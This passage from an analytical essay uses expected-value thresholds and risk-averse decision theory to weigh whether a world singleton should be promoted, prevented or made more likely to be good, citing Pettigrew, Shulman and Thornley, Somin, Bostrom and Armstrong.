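People who care mainly about those alive today might also demand a higher probability. They could live quite well in a multipolar world with a small risk of extinction each century, so their *M* might be 80, which gives a threshold of 80% when *B* is 0. The same small risk, repeated over thousands of centuries, greatly lowers *M* for someone who counts everyone who might ever live. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley point out that one prominent argument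 from the interests of future people implies reducing existential risk even if this requires extreme sacrifices from the present generation. They conclude that democratic governments can't base their policy on that argument. A government that wanted its citizens' support for a singleton would presumably have to show that it would be good for them as well as for future people.

Attitudes to risk matter too. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that morality need not require us to maximise expected value. He uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that lets cautious people give more weight to bad outcomes than their probability alone would justify. For a gamble between *G* and *B*, the theory replaces *p* with a function *R*(*p*), so that the gamble is worth:

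*B* + *R*(*p*) × (*G* − *B*)

One function Pettigrew considers, *R*(*p*) = *p*¹·⁵, describes a moderately cautious person, who would think a 50% chance of seeing 100 new species of bird about as good as seeing 35 for certain. If the ordinary threshold is *t*, this person needs *p*¹·⁵ to exceed *t*, so *p* must exceed *t* to the power of 2/3.

| Multipolar world | Bad singleton | Ordinary threshold | Cautious threshold |
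|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 40% | 54% |
| 40 | −100 | 70% | 79% |
| 10 | 0 | 10% | 22% |
| 10 | −100 | 55% | 67% |

The cautious thresholds are higher because the table treats the multipolar world as having a known value, but that world is also a gamble. If *B* is 0 and *M* is 40 because there is an 80% chance of 50 and a 20% chance of 0, the cautious person values the multipolar world at about 36, and the threshold falls from 54% to about 50%. If *M* is instead 10 because the chance of 50 is only 20%, the threshold falls from 22% to about 13%. Caution is therefore a weaker reason to oppose a singleton when the multipolar world is also risky.

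Caution can also lead to the alarming conclusion that extinction is better than a singleton that would probably be good. Suppose the only alternative to the singleton is extinction, with value 0, and a bad singleton is worth −100. The ordinary threshold for preferring the singleton is a 50% chance that it will be good, but the cautious threshold is about 63%, so a cautious person who put the chance at 60% would prefer extinction. Pettigrew reaches a similar conclusion about efforts to prolong humanity's future. He expects many readers to take it as a sign that something is wrong with the underlying moral view, but takes no side himself.

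It is also unclear whose caution should count. Pettigrew describes eight roped climbers on a dangerous mountain. They all value the summit and fear injury equally, but five would accept the risk of going on and three wouldn't. The leader can't consult them, and if she falls, they all will. He thinks she should turn back, because someone making a choice that could seriously harm others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. If he is right, the founders of a singleton shouldn't rely only on their own appetite for risk, since their choice could harm everyone else too. But humanity might not have a safe option like turning back, because staying divided could also be dangerous.

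### Promoting, preventing or improving

People can try to make a singleton more likely, make one less likely, or make whichever one forms better. If *s* is the chance that a singleton forms, the expected value of the future is:

*s*(*pG* + (1 − *p*)*B*) + (1 − *s*)*M*

Raising *s* helps if *p* is above the threshold and does harm if *p* is below it. Raising *p* always helps if *s* stays the same, because a good singleton is better than a bad one. The table shows the effect of changing one probability by ten percentage points, starting from a 30% chance that a singleton forms, with *G* at 100 and *M* at 40.

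| Chance that it is good | Value of a bad one | Make a singleton more likely | Make a singleton less likely | Make a good type more likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | +1 | −1 | +3 |
| 35% | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +3 |
| 50% | −100 | −4 | +4 | +6 |

Promoting a singleton is the hardest policy to justify, because its supporters need fairly good estimates of *p*, *B* and *M*, as well as a method that doesn't do too much damage. Gradual agreement between states has the advantage that people can stop halfway if what they are building starts to look dangerous.

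The case for prevention is strongest for people who expect most singletons to be bad. In his essay for the Cato Institute, Somin argues that a world government would have to override some of the world's diversity, because there would otherwise be no point in creating one. But a world government might control only engineered plagues and nuclear weapons and leave most of life alone. Somin is right, though, that almost any major policy for the whole world would harm some groups. Bostrom, who thinks a singleton will probably form eventually, allows that "enlightened resistance" might make one less likely if a singleton's harms and risks outweigh its benefits. Prevention has drawbacks too, especially if it means attacking a powerful project. It also has to keep working, since one failure could be permanent.

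People who disagree about whether a singleton should form can still agree on ways to improve whichever one does. Someone who hopes for a world republic and someone who dreads one can both want its officials to be accountable. Forethought takes this approach in its proposals for governing the first AGI project. Some improvements would help even if no singleton formed. Better ways to make AI follow instructions, for instance, could also protect a world of many states.

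In his post, Armstrong advised researchers not to debate whether a singleton should be completely transparent to its citizens, because the answer affects the decision to promote one only if a transparent singleton would be better than the divided world and an ordinary one worse. With a threshold of 40%, transparency that raised *p* from 35% to 45% would change the decision, but a rise from 50% to 60% wouldn't. A commenter objected that transparency still matters to anyone who is going to promote a singleton anyway. The objection seems right, because with *B* at 0, the rise from 50% to 60% adds 10 to the singleton's value, which may be more than its original advantage over the divided world.

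A reform that makes a singleton more likely to be good can still do harm if it also makes one more likely to form. People might stop resisting a project once it had a good constitution, even if the constitution removed only some of the danger. Suppose *s* is 30%, *p* is 50%, *B* is −100 and *M* is 40, so the future is worth 28 on average. A reform that raises *p* to 60% increases the singleton's average value from 0 to 20, which is still less than the 40 from staying divided. If the reform also raises the chance that a singleton forms to 40%, the future is worth 32, which is an improvement. If it raises that chance above 60%, the future is worth less than it was before the reform.
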